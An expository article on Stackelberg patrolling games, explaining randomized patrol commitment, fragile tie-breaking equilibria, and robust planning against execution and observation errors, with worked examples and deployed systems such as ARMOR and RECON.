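# Stackelberg patrolling games under execution uncertainty, and their use outside security

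## Patrol planning as a game between a defender and an attacker

A Stackelberg patrolling game is a mathematical model of patrol planning against an opponent who watches before acting. The defender has too few officers, dogs or boats to protect every place at once, and commits in advance to a randomized plan for using them. The attacker learns the plan and then chooses where to strike. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed markets in which one firm moves before its rival. Computer scientists began applying the model to real security schedules in the mid-2000s and later extended it to traffic enforcement, wildlife protection and privacy audits.

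Execution uncertainty is the possibility that a patrol will not go as the defender planned. An officer may stop to write a citation, miss a train or leave for an emergency. The basic model does not account for these interruptions.

### Why patrols should be random, and how random

The police at Los Angeles International Airport cannot watch every road and terminal at all hours. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, point out that if checkpoints and dog patrols follow a fixed timetable, an attacker can learn it and plan around it. Randomizing removes the pattern, but the police must still decide how often to patrol each place, and the obvious answers are poor.

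Treating all places alike wastes officers on unimportant ones. Weighting each place by its value is better, but Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) argue in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* that an intelligent attacker will look at the weights and adjust. They also criticize patrols based on past incidents, which only react and so leave the attacker a step ahead. Asking a sergeant to improvise doesn't solve the problem either, because people are bad at producing random sequences and fall into habits, as Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues (2012) note in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*. The defender therefore needs to compute the probability of patrolling each place in a way that accounts for the attacker's reaction.

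### Committing to odds

A definite plan, such as "dogs at terminals 1, 3 and 6 today", is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over definite plans, and the defender draws one plan from it each day. She can gain by committing to a mixed strategy in advance, as *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates with a small abstract game. Player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

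| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, player 1 does better with Up whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can work this out, so he plays Left and each gets 1. If player 1 instead commits to Down before player 2 moves, player 2 prefers Right (1 instead of 0), and player 1 gets 2. She can do better still by committing to a fair coin toss between Up and Down. Player 2 then expects 0.5 from either column, and if he chooses Right, player 1 averages 2.5. Commitment only works if player 1 can't change her choice later. Once player 2 has chosen Right, she would like to switch to Up and get 3, and if player 2 expected that, he would not have chosen Right.

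Player 2 must also not see how the coin lands until he has moved. If he could, he would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and player 1 would average 1.5, which is worse than committing to Down. The advantage therefore depends on player 2 knowing the probabilities but not the result of the flip. At an airport, for example, the attacker might know that a dog team visits terminal 2 on four days in five, but not whether it will visit today.

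*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) lays out the standard argument, based on reputation, for assuming that attackers know the patrol frequencies but not the day's patrol. The defender has to act every day, but the attacker can watch for weeks before doing anything. He sees how often each patrol occurs, and the defender acquires a reputation for those frequencies. He learns only the frequencies, because each day's patrol is drawn independently.

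The assumption that attackers observe the defender's strategy before acting is reasonable for uniformed patrols at an airport but weaker elsewhere. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) mentions attackers who decide that surveillance isn't worthwhile, and undercover officers, whom nobody can observe. In such cases, a model in which both sides move at once may be more accurate. The usual solution to that model is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. The defender then seems to face a dilemma over which model to use for planning.

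Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in a large class of security games, every optimal commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the defender can use the same plan whether or not the attacker is watching. The result holds when an officer who can cover a set of targets on one schedule can also cover any part of that set. In their experiments, exceptions were very rare even without this condition, but they became fairly common once the attacker could strike several targets at the same time.

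Partly visible security is a difficult middle case. Conitzer describes a guard who can stand at one visible post or at either of two hidden ones. She can build a reputation for how often she appears at the visible post, but not for how she divides her time between the hidden posts, because nobody sees it. An attacker therefore has reason to believe a promise about the hidden posts only if keeping it is in her interest anyway.

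### Targets, coverage and payoffs

A target is a place, or a place at a given time, that the attacker may strike and the defender may cover. Coverage is the probability that the defender's plan protects the target. If the defender has two definite plans, one protecting targets 1 and 2 and the other protecting targets 2 and 3, and uses each half the time, coverage is 1 at target 2 and 0.5 at the other two.

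Each target carries four payoffs: one for each side if the attacker strikes it while it is covered, and one for each side if he strikes it uncovered. Jain and colleagues give an example in which the defender gets 5 for a covered attack and −20 for an uncovered one, while the attacker gets −10 and 30. With coverage c, the expected payoffs from an attack on this target are

- defender: 5c − 20(1 − c) = 25c − 20
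- attacker: −10c + 30(1 − c) = 30 − 40c

If the defender covers the target with probability one half, the attacker's expected payoff is 10 and the defender's is −7.5. The attacker's expected payoff falls to zero when coverage reaches three quarters. The model always assumes that covering the attacked target helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

It also assumes that nothing else about the day's schedule matters. If a bomb goes off in terminal 1, the loss is the same whether the dogs were in terminal 2 or terminal 3. This simplification is very useful because it reduces the defender's plan to one coverage number per target. With 10 officers and 100 targets, the defender works with 100 coverage numbers instead of about 17 trillion possible placements. The shortcut needs more care when one officer must cover a fixed set of targets, such as an air marshal's outbound and return flights, because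 some lists of coverage numbers then correspond to no feasible set of schedules.

The payoffs are estimates. For the port of Boston, a contracted firm of risk analysts estimated them from economic damage, injury and loss of life, according to *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012), which describes the United States Coast Guard's patrol software.

### Best response and equilibrium

A player's best response is the choice that gives the highest expected payoff against the other player's strategy. The attacker simply compares his expected payoffs across targets and strikes where his payoff is highest. The defender's problem is harder because changing her coverage may change which target he attacks.

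The usual solution is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. It pairs a defender's plan with an attacker's response such that

1. the attacker strikes a target that is a best response to the plan;
2. if several targets tie for best, he strikes the one the defender prefers;
3. no other plan would pay the defender more, once the attacker has responded to it in the same way.

The tie-breaking rule can be justified, even though it looks very generous to the defender. *Stackelberg Security Games*, a survey by Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), repeats the argument that she can usually shift a little coverage to make the attacker strictly prefer the target she has in mind, while losing almost nothing herself. The rule also has a technical justification, because an optimal plan may not exist if the attacker breaks ties against her.

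In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The attacker's best choice for himself is therefore the worst for the defender, so her maximin strategy, the one with the highest payoff in the worst case, is also her strong Stackelberg strategy. Security games are often not zero-sum. For instance, an attacker may value the publicity from a failed attack even though it does the defender little harm. The coast guard system nevertheless started from a zero-sum game. An and colleagues say this was for simplicity, since separate payoffs for the attacker take more work to estimate.

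The defender may also not know which type of attacker she faces. The airport model allowed for several types, and Pita and colleagues mention serious terrorists, drug smugglers and petty criminals. Each type has its own payoffs, and the defender knows only how probable each one is. She chooses the plan with the best average result, given that each type will respond to it in its own way. Game theorists call this a Bayesian game. With one type, standard methods find the best mixed strategy in time that grows moderately with the size of the payoff table, but with many types the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases.

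### A game with two targets

*Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* (Yin, Jain and colleagues, 2011) uses a game small enough to solve by hand. The defender has one resource, such as a dog team, to protect two targets.

| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 10 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
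| Target 2 | 0 | −10 | −1 | 1 |

The attacker is indifferent between the targets, but the defender would prefer an attack on target 1. Her payoff there is 10 if she stops the attack and 0 if it succeeds, whereas her best possible payoff at target 2 is 0.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the coverages of the two targets, which can add up to at most 1. The attacker's expected payoff is 1 − 2x₁ at target 1 and 1 − 2x₂ at target 2, so he attacks the target with lower coverage. The defender's expected payoff is 10x₁ if he attacks target 1 and −10 + 10x₂ if he attacks target 2. Her best plan can be found with a general method that Conitzer describes. For each target, she finds the plan with the highest payoff to her among those that make attacking that target a best response for the attacker. She then chooses the better of the two plans.

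- For the attacker to choose target 1, x₁ must not exceed x₂, so x₁ is at most 0.5. The defender gets at most 10 × 0.5 = 5.
- For him to choose target 2, x₂ must not exceed x₁, so x₂ is at most 0.5. The defender gets at most −10 + 10 × 0.5 = −5.

She therefore aims to draw the attack to target 1 and covers each target with probability 0.5. The attacker's expected payoff is then 0 at both targets, so he is indifferent. Under the tie-breaking rule, he attacks target 1, and the defender's expected payoff is 5.

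With coverage of 0.49 on target 1 and 0.51 on target 2, the attacker would strictly prefer target 1 and the defender would get 4.9. With 0.499 and 0.501, she would get 4.99. She can get as close to 5 as she likes by moving the coverage closer to an even split. At an exactly even split, she would get −5 if the attacker broke the tie by choosing target 2. Small errors in coverage near the tie could also lead him to choose target 2.

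A maximin defender would instead keep the dog team at target 2 all the time and get 0 wherever the attack came. The 5-point difference between the two plans is what the defender gains by knowing the attacker's payoffs and trusting him to act on them.

This kind of indifference also arises in other games. Sinha and colleagues solve a game with four targets and two resources in which a successful attack is worth 1, 2, 4 and 10 to the attacker. The equilibrium coverages are about 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.66, and their payoffs imply that he expects zero at all four targets. If ties are broken in her favour, the defender loses 0.5. If she had spread her resources evenly, with coverage of 0.5 at every target, he would have attacked the most valuable one and she would have lost 6.

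### Early deployments

Software built on this theory went into use quickly. Police at Los Angeles airport began using a program called ARMOR to randomize road checkpoints in August 2007 and dog patrols that November. The Federal Air Marshal Service, which places armed officers on flights, has used a program called IRIS since October 2009, at first only to a limited extent. The coast guard has used a program called PROTECT to schedule patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011.

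### When the patrol differs from the plan

The equilibrium behind these schedules depends on the defender carrying out her mixed strategy exactly and on the attacker perceiving it exactly. Yin and colleagues questioned both assumptions, using the airport as their example. Suppose that ARMOR sends two dog teams to terminals 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. If the team due at terminal 2 sometimes has to leave for an urgent cargo inspection, the real coverage of that terminal is below the scheduled 0.8, which is an example of execution uncertainty.

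Observation uncertainty is the possible difference between the actual patrol and what the attacker believes about it. The dog team may be at terminal 2 as planned, but an attacker watching from the kerb may miss it. He may also mistake an officer walking across the hall for a patrol.

The attacker's mistaken beliefs about coverage and the defender's failures to carry out the planned patrol affect the game at different points. The attacker chooses a target based on the coverage he believes is in place, but the outcome of his attack depends on the actual coverage. A mistaken belief can lead him to choose a different terminal. If a dog team has left its terminal, an attack there is more likely to succeed, and the attacker may also change his target if he notices.

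Treating an absence as a small error in a probability doesn't determine what the officers should do with the rest of their shift. To address this, Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014) used a Markov decision process (MDP) in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty and a Case Study*. An MDP is a model of step-by-step choices in which each action leads from the present state to the next with known probabilities and may earn a reward. In a patrol, the state is the unit's location and the time, and an action such as boarding a train usually, but not always, takes the unit where it meant to go.

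## Checking whether an optimal plan survives small errors

Before anyone goes on patrol, a defender can check whether her plan depends on a tie. She needs only the payoffs and the planned coverage.

1. Compute the attacker's expected payoff at every target.
2. List the targets where it is highest. These are his best responses.
3. Compute the defender's expected payoff from an attack on each listed target.
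4. Subtract the lowest of these payoffs from the one she is counting on.

*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) calls the result the gap and calls an optimal plan unstable if the gap is above zero.

In the two-target game of the previous section, an even split of coverage leaves the attacker indifferent. The defender expects 5 if he strikes target 1 and −5 if he strikes target 2. Yin and colleagues point out that an infinitesimal loss of coverage at target 2 is enough to make him strike there. Suppose the dog team sometimes leaves early and the real coverage at target 2 drops from 0.5 to 0.499. The attacker now expects 0.002 at target 2 and 0 at target 1, so he strikes target 2 and the defender's payoff is −5.01. The missing coverage accounts for only 0.01 of her loss, and the other 10 comes from his change of target.

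A game from Korzhyk and colleagues has three targets and one patrol. The attacker gets 1 for striking an uncovered target and 0 for striking a covered one. The defender gets 0 if the struck target is uncovered and 1, 2 or 3, depending on the target, if it is covered. Her optimal commitment is to cover each target a third of the time.

| | Attacker expects | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
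| Target 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Target 3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The defender is counting on a payoff of 1 but may get 1/3, a gap of 2/3, because all three targets tie for the attacker. Her maximin plan, with coverages of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, would have given her 6/11 whichever target was attacked.

### Why favourable ties are a reasonable assumption

The standard defence of favourable tie-breaking rests on a result by von Stengel and Zamir (2010). *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* shows that the defender's optimistic and pessimistic values are equal in generic games. The optimistic value is the most she can expect if every tie goes her way, and the pessimistic value is the most she can reach, or get arbitrarily close to, if every tie goes against her. Generic games are those that don't depend on an exact coincidence among the payoffs. Such coincidences have probability zero if the payoffs are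 drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

In the two-target game, the defender can get as close to 5 as she likes by covering target 2 slightly more than target 1, so the pessimistic value is also 5. This value does not depend on assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour.

The argument is weaker when several followers respond to one another as well as to the leader. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) accepts that a single indifferent follower might choose what the leader prefers. But several followers may have more than one equilibrium among themselves, and the one the leader prefers may be needlessly bad for them. In the paper, the leader therefore plans for the equilibrium that leaves it worst off.

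### Optimal mixed plans are usually unstable

Bulinski and colleagues studied the optimal plan itself rather than the value the defender can approach. They proved that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single optimal commitment, which is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. If only the leader's payoffs are random, a mixed optimum is still unstable, but a pure one may be unstable too.

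The proof divides the leader's possible plans into regions according to which follower response is best. Within a region, the leader's payoff changes linearly with her plan, so the maximum lies at a corner. If the optimal corner is not a pure plan, it also belongs to a neighbouring region, and the follower is indifferent there. The plan can then be stable only if the leader's payoffs from the tied responses are exactly equal, which has probability zero for random payoffs.

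The coin toss between Up and Down in the previous section is an example. It leaves player 2 indifferent, but player 1 gets 2.5 if player 2 chooses Right and only 0.5 if he chooses Left, a gap of 2. Bulinski and colleagues analyze a game with the same payoffs for player 2, where an even mix is stable only if player 1's two payoffs in the left column add up to the same amount as her two payoffs in the right column. In the coin toss example the sums are 1 and 5, so the even mix is not stable.

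They also bound how often the gap is too small to matter. If the leader's payoffs are uniformly distributed between −W and W, the probability that the optimal plan is mixed and has a gap of at most g is no more than a constant times g/W. The bound doesn't imply that most games have a large gap, because the optimal plan may be pure. The constant also grows with the number of plans and corners, so for a game with trillions of patrol assignments the bound may well exceed 1 and give no information.

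This instability is compatible with von Stengel and Zamir's result because theirs concerns plans near the optimum. In the two-target game, the gap is 10 at an even split but zero when coverage is 0.49 on target 1 and 0.51 on target 2, where the attacker has only one best response. However, he prefers target 1 by only 0.04, and he will switch if coverage of target 2 falls by more than 0.02. Moving ε of coverage from target 1 to target 2 lowers the defender's payoff by 10ε and protects her against losing up to 2ε of coverage at target 2, so the closer her payoff is to 5, the smaller the error that will make the attacker switch.

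### When indifference makes a security plan fragile

Bulinski and colleagues extend their warning to security games, but their theorem doesn't strictly cover those games because it assumes that every entry in the payoff table is drawn independently. In a security game with 10 officers and 100 targets, the table has trillions of rows, but only 200 numbers, two for each target, determine all the defender's payoffs. Independent sampling would almost never produce such a table.

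A formula from Korzhyk and colleagues settles the question directly for one important class of games, in which the defender has K interchangeable officers and each can cover any single target. Let E be the lowest level to which she can hold the attacker's best expected payoff. For a target that pays him U uncovered and C covered, her optimal coverage is

(U − E) / (U − C)

if U is at least E, and zero otherwise. The formula holds as long as no target has C exactly equal to E. It sets coverage so that the attacker expects exactly E at every target she covers. Each coverage is below 1 and together they add up to K, so she must be mixing, and at least K + 1 targets must tie.

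The formula contains only the attacker's payoffs, so it does not make the defender's payoffs equal across the tied targets. If they differ, her plan is fragile. An optimal plan in this class of games is therefore always mixed and almost always unstable. A police force can calculate its exact gap from the payoffs it has already estimated.

Zero-sum games are the exception because if the attacker expects the same payoff at two targets, so does the defender. The gap between the defender's payoffs is then zero, and small losses of coverage cause only small losses of payoff. The coast guard's first model in Boston was zero-sum, so its plans avoided this kind of fragility, at least to the extent that the real payoffs were also opposed.

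### Schedules that rule out small adjustments

To move away from a tie, the defender has to lower coverage at one target without changing it at the others. She may not be able to do this if a patrol has to cover a fixed group of targets. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one patrol that can either visit targets 1, 2 and 3 together or guard target 4.

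| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Target 2 | 100 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Target 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 |
| Target 4 | 30 | −3 | −8 | 4 |

In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the patrol makes the three-target round half the time. The attacker's expected payoff is 0 at targets 1, 2 and 3 and −2 at target 4. Under the tie-breaking rule, he attacks target 2, which gives the defender an expected payoff of 50. But no adjustment makes him strictly prefer target 2. If the patrol makes the round slightly less often, he prefers target 3, and if slightly more often, target 1. Either way the defender gets about 0. The best she can reliably obtain is about 8.8, by making the round just over 9/14 of the time so that he attacks target 4.

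The example depends on an exact coincidence, since the attacker's payoffs at the first three targets all reach zero at the same coverage. If a successful attack on target 2 were worth 2.1 to him instead of 2, he would strictly prefer target 2 whenever the patrol made the round between about 47% and 52% of the time, and the defender could secure roughly 52. If it were worth 1.9, target 2 would never be a best response. In any security game, if a target can tie for the attacker's best choice but never be strictly best, any small increase in its value to him would make him strictly prefer it at some coverage. Von Stengel and Zamir's argument therefore still holds for generic payoffs, but here a difference too small for any risk analyst to measure determines whether the defender can secure roughly 52 or only 8.8.

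Coincidences are also more common when analysts score targets on a coarse scale. Guo and colleagues generated random games with whole-number rewards from 0 to 5 and penalties from −5 to 0. In ten settings with 400 to 800 targets, 18% to 38% of games had an equilibrium payoff higher than the defender could reliably obtain near her plan. In 4% to 14% of games, a different plan would have guaranteed her more. Finer payoff scales would probably reduce these shares.

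One proposed alternative to the usual equilibrium is the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, which is roughly the best plan among those aimed at a target the attacker can be made to strictly prefer. Computing it took almost the same time as computing the usual equilibrium. The two solutions coincide if the attacked target has some coverage and a patrol may skip any stop on its route, because the defender can then lower coverage at the intended target without changing it elsewhere. Airport dog teams that guard one terminal at a time meet the condition on skipping stops, but air marshals don't, because they can't leave halfway through a round trip.

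### If the attacker cannot observe the plan

Korzhyk and colleagues also assumed the defender can skip stops when they proved that every optimal commitment is a Nash equilibrium strategy. Their proof uses the fact that a defender's Nash strategies in a security game are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best payoff. If an optimal commitment left the attacker with more than this minimum, the defender could raise coverage at all his best targets while keeping them his best targets. She would then do better whichever of them he attacked, so the original commitment could not have been optimal.

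If stops can't be skipped, the two kinds of plan may differ widely. In one example, a single patrol covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Target 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| Targets 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The defender strongly prefers an attack on target 1. Her optimal commitment splits the patrol evenly between the two pairs of targets, which leaves the attacker indifferent between targets 1 and 2 and gives her an expected payoff of 9.5. But the attacker never wants to attack targets 3 or 4, so if he can't observe her plan, she has no reason to patrol them. Her only Nash strategy is to cover targets 1 and 2 all the time. The attacker then chooses target 2, and she gets −2. The even split also fails the tie check, because an attack on target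 2 would give her −2.5.

Such cases made up fewer than 6% of random games with ten targets and one attack, and the share fell to zero as the number of available schedules grew. They are more common with several simultaneous attacks because a defender who commits in public may guard a sensitive target only to deter an attack on it. If nobody can see the officer there, the officer deters no one, and the defender does better to send the officer where that would reduce the damage most.

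The same optimal plan can give the defender different payoffs depending on whether the attacker watches. In the two-target game, covering each target half the time is optimal either way. She expects a payoff of 5 if he watches, because she can steer him to target 1. If he doesn't, she can't steer him, and the only Nash equilibrium has him striking each target with probability one half, which reduces her expected payoff to 0.

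### Allowing for near-best responses

A more cautious defender can allow for an attacker who makes small mistakes. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) models an attacker who may choose any target whose expected payoff is less than δ below his best. The defender assumes he will pick whichever of these is worst for her, and chooses the plan that gives her the highest payoff under that assumption. She doesn't need to know whether he has misjudged her coverage, she has misjudged his payoffs, or he has reasoned badly.

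In the two-target game, the defender has to make target 1 better for the attacker by at least δ. Coverages of 0.5 − δ/4 on target 1 and 0.5 + δ/4 on target 2 are just enough, and give her a payoff of 5 − 2.5δ. For δ = 0.1, the coverages are 0.475 and 0.525 and her payoff is 4.75. At δ = 2, her payoff is 0 and her plan is the maximin plan.

Gan and colleagues proved that the robust payoff never rises as δ grows and always lies between the strong Stackelberg payoff and the maximin payoff. They also bounded the defender's loss from allowing for errors. Let M be the largest margin by which she can make the attacker prefer any target she names. If all payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and δ is below M, allowing for errors of size δ lowers her payoff by at most δ/M. In the two-target game, M is 2 before scaling, and the bound allows a loss of up to 10δ, four times the actual loss.

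Gan and colleagues constructed a game in which the robust plan outperforms both the strong Stackelberg plan and the maximin plan by at least a quarter of the payoff scale. However, even approximating the robust plan closely is NP-hard in general. The running time of their exact method can double with each added target, so it suits games with few targets.

Their definition deals with mistakes in the attacker's choice. A missed patrol also lowers the defender's payoff at the target the attacker chooses. Yin and colleagues' method, RECON, accounts for both effects by setting separate limits on errors in execution and in observation.

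### Flipped ties and broken schedules

A patrol can also fail without any change in the attacker's behaviour. If a fare inspector misses her train while writing a citation, the rest of her schedule is still based on her having caught it. Delle Fave and colleagues describe fare inspections in which evaders interrupted officers so often that fixed schedules became useless. *Game-theoretic randomization for security patrolling with dynamic execution uncertainty*, by Jiang, Yin and colleagues, reports experiments in which even a low rate of interruptions had a large effect in some real-world settings.

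A zero-sum model protects the defender from flipped ties but not from broken schedules. One early delay can remove coverage from every later stop, whatever the payoffs are. Calculating the gap won't reveal this problem, because the calculation assumes the patrols deliver the planned coverage. Shifting a little coverage gives the defender a margin against a flipped tie, but it doesn't help an officer who has missed her train and needs to know where to go next.

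## Planning against errors of known maximum size

A defender often can't predict how far her patrols will depart from the plan, but she may be able to estimate the maximum. An airport police force might be confident, for example, that a dog team scheduled for terminal 2 on 80% of days will be there on at least 70%. Yin and colleagues designed RECON (Risk-averse Execution Considering Observational Noise) for this situation. It computes the plan with the highest worst-case payoff, assuming the errors stay within the defender's limits.

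### Planned, actual and observed coverage

RECON uses three coverage numbers for each target:

- x, the coverage the defender plans;
- y, the coverage her officers provide, which lies within α of x;
- z, the coverage the attacker believes is in place, which lies within β of y.

The parameter α limits execution error and β limits observation error, and both can differ from target to target. Coverage always stays between 0 and 1. At terminal 2, if x = 0.8 and α = 0.1, actual coverage can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. If actual coverage is 0.7 and β = 0.05, the attacker's estimate of it can be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.75.

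The attacker chooses his target according to z, but the defender's payoff depends on y. For each plan x, she finds the combination of errors that would give her the lowest payoff after the attacker responds. That payoff is what the plan guarantees, and she chooses the plan with the highest guarantee.

The limits apply to each target separately, so the worst case can combine a shortfall at one terminal with a surplus at all the others. The actual coverages need not add up to the number of dog teams she has. Yin and colleagues point out that an extra team sometimes becomes available, but extra coverage at every other terminal at once is unlikely, so the guarantee is somewhat conservative.

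### Which targets the attacker could choose

The defender can avoid searching through every combination of errors because target j looks most attractive when its coverage appears as low as possible and coverage everywhere else appears as high as possible. Since z lies within α + β of x, the lowest apparent coverage at target j is xⱼ − αⱼ − βⱼ, or 0 if that is negative. The highest apparent coverage at any other target i is xᵢ + αᵢ + βᵢ, or 1 if that is greater than 1.

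Let Aⱼ⁺ be the attacker's expected payoff at target j when its coverage looks lowest, and Aᵢ⁻ his expected payoff at target i when its coverage looks highest. Errors could lead him to attack target j exactly when

Aⱼ⁺ ≥ Aᵢ⁻ for every target i.

If the condition fails, he prefers some other target to j whatever the errors are. If it holds, the extreme errors just described make target j a best response.

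The actual coverage at target j is at least xⱼ − αⱼ, or 0 if that is negative. Let Dⱼ⁻ be the defender's expected payoff from an attack on j at this minimum coverage. The dog team may turn up at a target less often than planned, and the attacker may choose that same target because he underestimates even the coverage that remains. The plan therefore guarantees the defender only the lowest Dⱼ⁻ among the targets he could be led to attack.

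Execution error affects the list of possible targets and also lowers the defender's payoff, while observation error affects only the list. The defender therefore can't add the two limits together and treat the sum as observation error.

### The two-target game repaired

In the two-target game, the attacker strikes whichever target looks less protected. The defender wants him to strike target 1, where her expected payoff is 10y₁, rather than target 2, where it is −10 + 10y₂.

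Suppose that her patrols run exactly as planned but the attacker may misjudge coverage by up to 0.1. Target 2 has to look better protected than target 1 even if he underestimates its coverage by 0.1 and overestimates the coverage of target 1 by 0.1:

x₂ − 0.1 > x₁ + 0.1

With one dog team, x₁ must be just below 0.4 and x₂ just above 0.6. The attacker then always chooses target 1, and the defender is guaranteed almost 4. At exactly 0.4 and 0.6, the attacker might see 0.5 at both targets and choose target 2, which would give the defender −4.

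Now suppose the attacker sees coverage perfectly but actual coverage may differ from the plan by up to 0.1. Coverage could fall by 0.1 at target 2 and rise by 0.1 at target 1, so the defender needs the same margin and chooses the same plan. Her guarantee is lower, however, at only about 3, because coverage at target 1 could also fall, from almost 0.4 to almost 0.3.

The table compares three plans, with coverages of 0.39 and 0.61 standing in for the repaired plan.

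| Coverage of targets 1 and 2 | No error | Observation error up to 0.1 | Execution error up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (standard equilibrium) | 5 | −5 | −6 |
| 0.39 and 0.61 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 0 and 1 (maximin) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For small errors in this game, the defender's best guarantee is just under 5 − 20α − 10β, where α is the maximum execution error and β is the maximum observation error. Execution error therefore lowers the guarantee twice as much as observation error of the same size. If α and β are both 0.1, the defender covers the targets with probabilities near 0.3 and 0.7 and is guaranteed about 2.

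If the attacker may accept a target up to 0.4 below his best, Gan and colleagues' model of near-best responses leads to the same plan as allowing for an observation error of 0.1.

### From no error to unlimited error

With both limits at zero, RECON returns the strong Stackelberg plan, apart from a tiny margin to avoid ties. If observation error is unlimited, the attacker may believe anything and so may strike anywhere, and the defender's best plan is the maximin plan. In the two-target game, this is already true at β = 0.5. If execution error is unlimited, actual coverage may fall to zero at any target whatever she plans, so every plan guarantees her the same payoff, which is −10 in the two-target game.

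In *Addressing Execution and Observation Error in Security Games*, Jain, Yin and colleagues computed the guarantees between these extremes for a game with five targets and one resource.

| Execution error (α) | Observation error (β) | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.31 |
| 0 | 0.02 | −0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.55 |
| 0.02 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −1.70 |
| 0 | 1 | −2.31 |
| 1 | any | −6.00 |

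The limits add up to 0.02 in three of the rows, and the guarantee falls as more of that total comes from execution error. The difference between −0.49 and −0.60 is roughly the defender's loss when coverage drops by 0.02 at the target she expects the attacker to choose.

### Computing the plan

With many targets, the defender needs a computer to find the best plan. Yin and colleagues wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which combines linear constraints with variables that must be whole numbers. For each target i, a variable qᵢ is 1 if the attacker could be led to attack it and 0 if he couldn't. The program maximizes the guarantee v_d under these constraints:

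- v_a is the largest Aᵢ⁻. A target has to look at least this good for the attacker to choose it.
- Aᵢ⁺ ≤ v_a + Mqᵢ − ε, where M is a very large number and ε a very small one. The program can set qᵢ to 0 only if target i always looks worse than v_a.
- v_d ≤ Dᵢ⁻ + M(1 − qᵢ). If qᵢ is 1, the guarantee can't exceed the defender's lowest payoff at target i. If qᵢ is 0, the large M removes the restriction.
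- The planned coverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to no more than the number of resources.

Setting every qᵢ to 0 would improve the program's objective value, but that requires using coverage to make those targets unattractive. The small ε ensures that a tie counts against the defender.

Programs of this kind are NP-hard in general. Solvers usually split the problem into branches by fixing some of the yes-or-no variables, and abandon a branch once they can show it contains no plan better than the best found so far. Starting with a good plan lets the solver abandon more branches early, and Yin and colleagues devised two ways to find one.

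The a-RECON method does not apply the rule that coverage can't go below 0 when it calculates Aᵢ⁺ and Dᵢ⁻, so a planned coverage of 0.05 with a possible error of 0.2 counts as −0.15. This exaggerates both the target's appeal to the attacker and the defender's loss, so the true guarantee of any plan it finds is at least as high as the calculated one. The simplified program also has fewer yes-or-no variables.

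The other method, i-RECON, calculates how much coverage each target needs. To guarantee v_d, the defender can either keep a target off the attacker's list or cover it well enough that an attack there still pays her v_d. The required coverages are

- to keep it off the list: (U − v_a + ε) / (U − C) + α + β, where U and C are the attacker's payoffs at that target uncovered and covered;
- to make an attack there acceptable: (v_d − u) / (c − u) + α, where u and c are the defender's payoffs uncovered and covered.

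She needs only the smaller of the two coverages. In the two-target game with β = 0.1, a guarantee of 4 corresponds to v_a = 0. Target 1 then needs coverage of 0.4 to make an attack acceptable, and target 2 needs just over 0.6 to stay off the list. Together, these use up her one dog team.

Choosing the smaller requirement at every target makes the problem hard. i-RECON avoids the choice by fixing the difference between the two requirements at its value from the previous round. This leaves ordinary linear programs, which computers solve quickly. i-RECON alternately raises v_d and updates v_a until neither changes much, and the guarantee never falls from one round to the next.

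In tests by Jain and colleagues with 80 targets and both errors up to 0.1, the full program took 3,948 seconds on its own and explored 7.6 million branches. With a starting plan from a-RECON, it took 52 seconds and explored 94,000 branches. With one from i-RECON, it took 22 seconds and explored 28,000. With errors up to 0.01, a-RECON was faster than i-RECON.

### How much RECON protects

Yin and colleagues compared plans on random games with up to 80 targets and enough resources to cover 20% of them. They drew the defender's payoffs for covered attacks and the attacker's for uncovered ones uniformly from 1 to 10, and the other payoffs from −10 to −1. They calculated each plan's payoff under the worst permitted errors and averaged the results over 39 trials. The comparison included plans from COBRA, an earlier method that allows for an attacker who has limited observations and may choose a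 target that is only close to the best.

| Plan | Worst-case payoff with 80 targets and errors up to 0.1 |
|---|---|
| RECON | −0.7 |
| Maximin | −4.1 |
| Standard equilibrium | −8.0 |
| COBRA | −8.4 |

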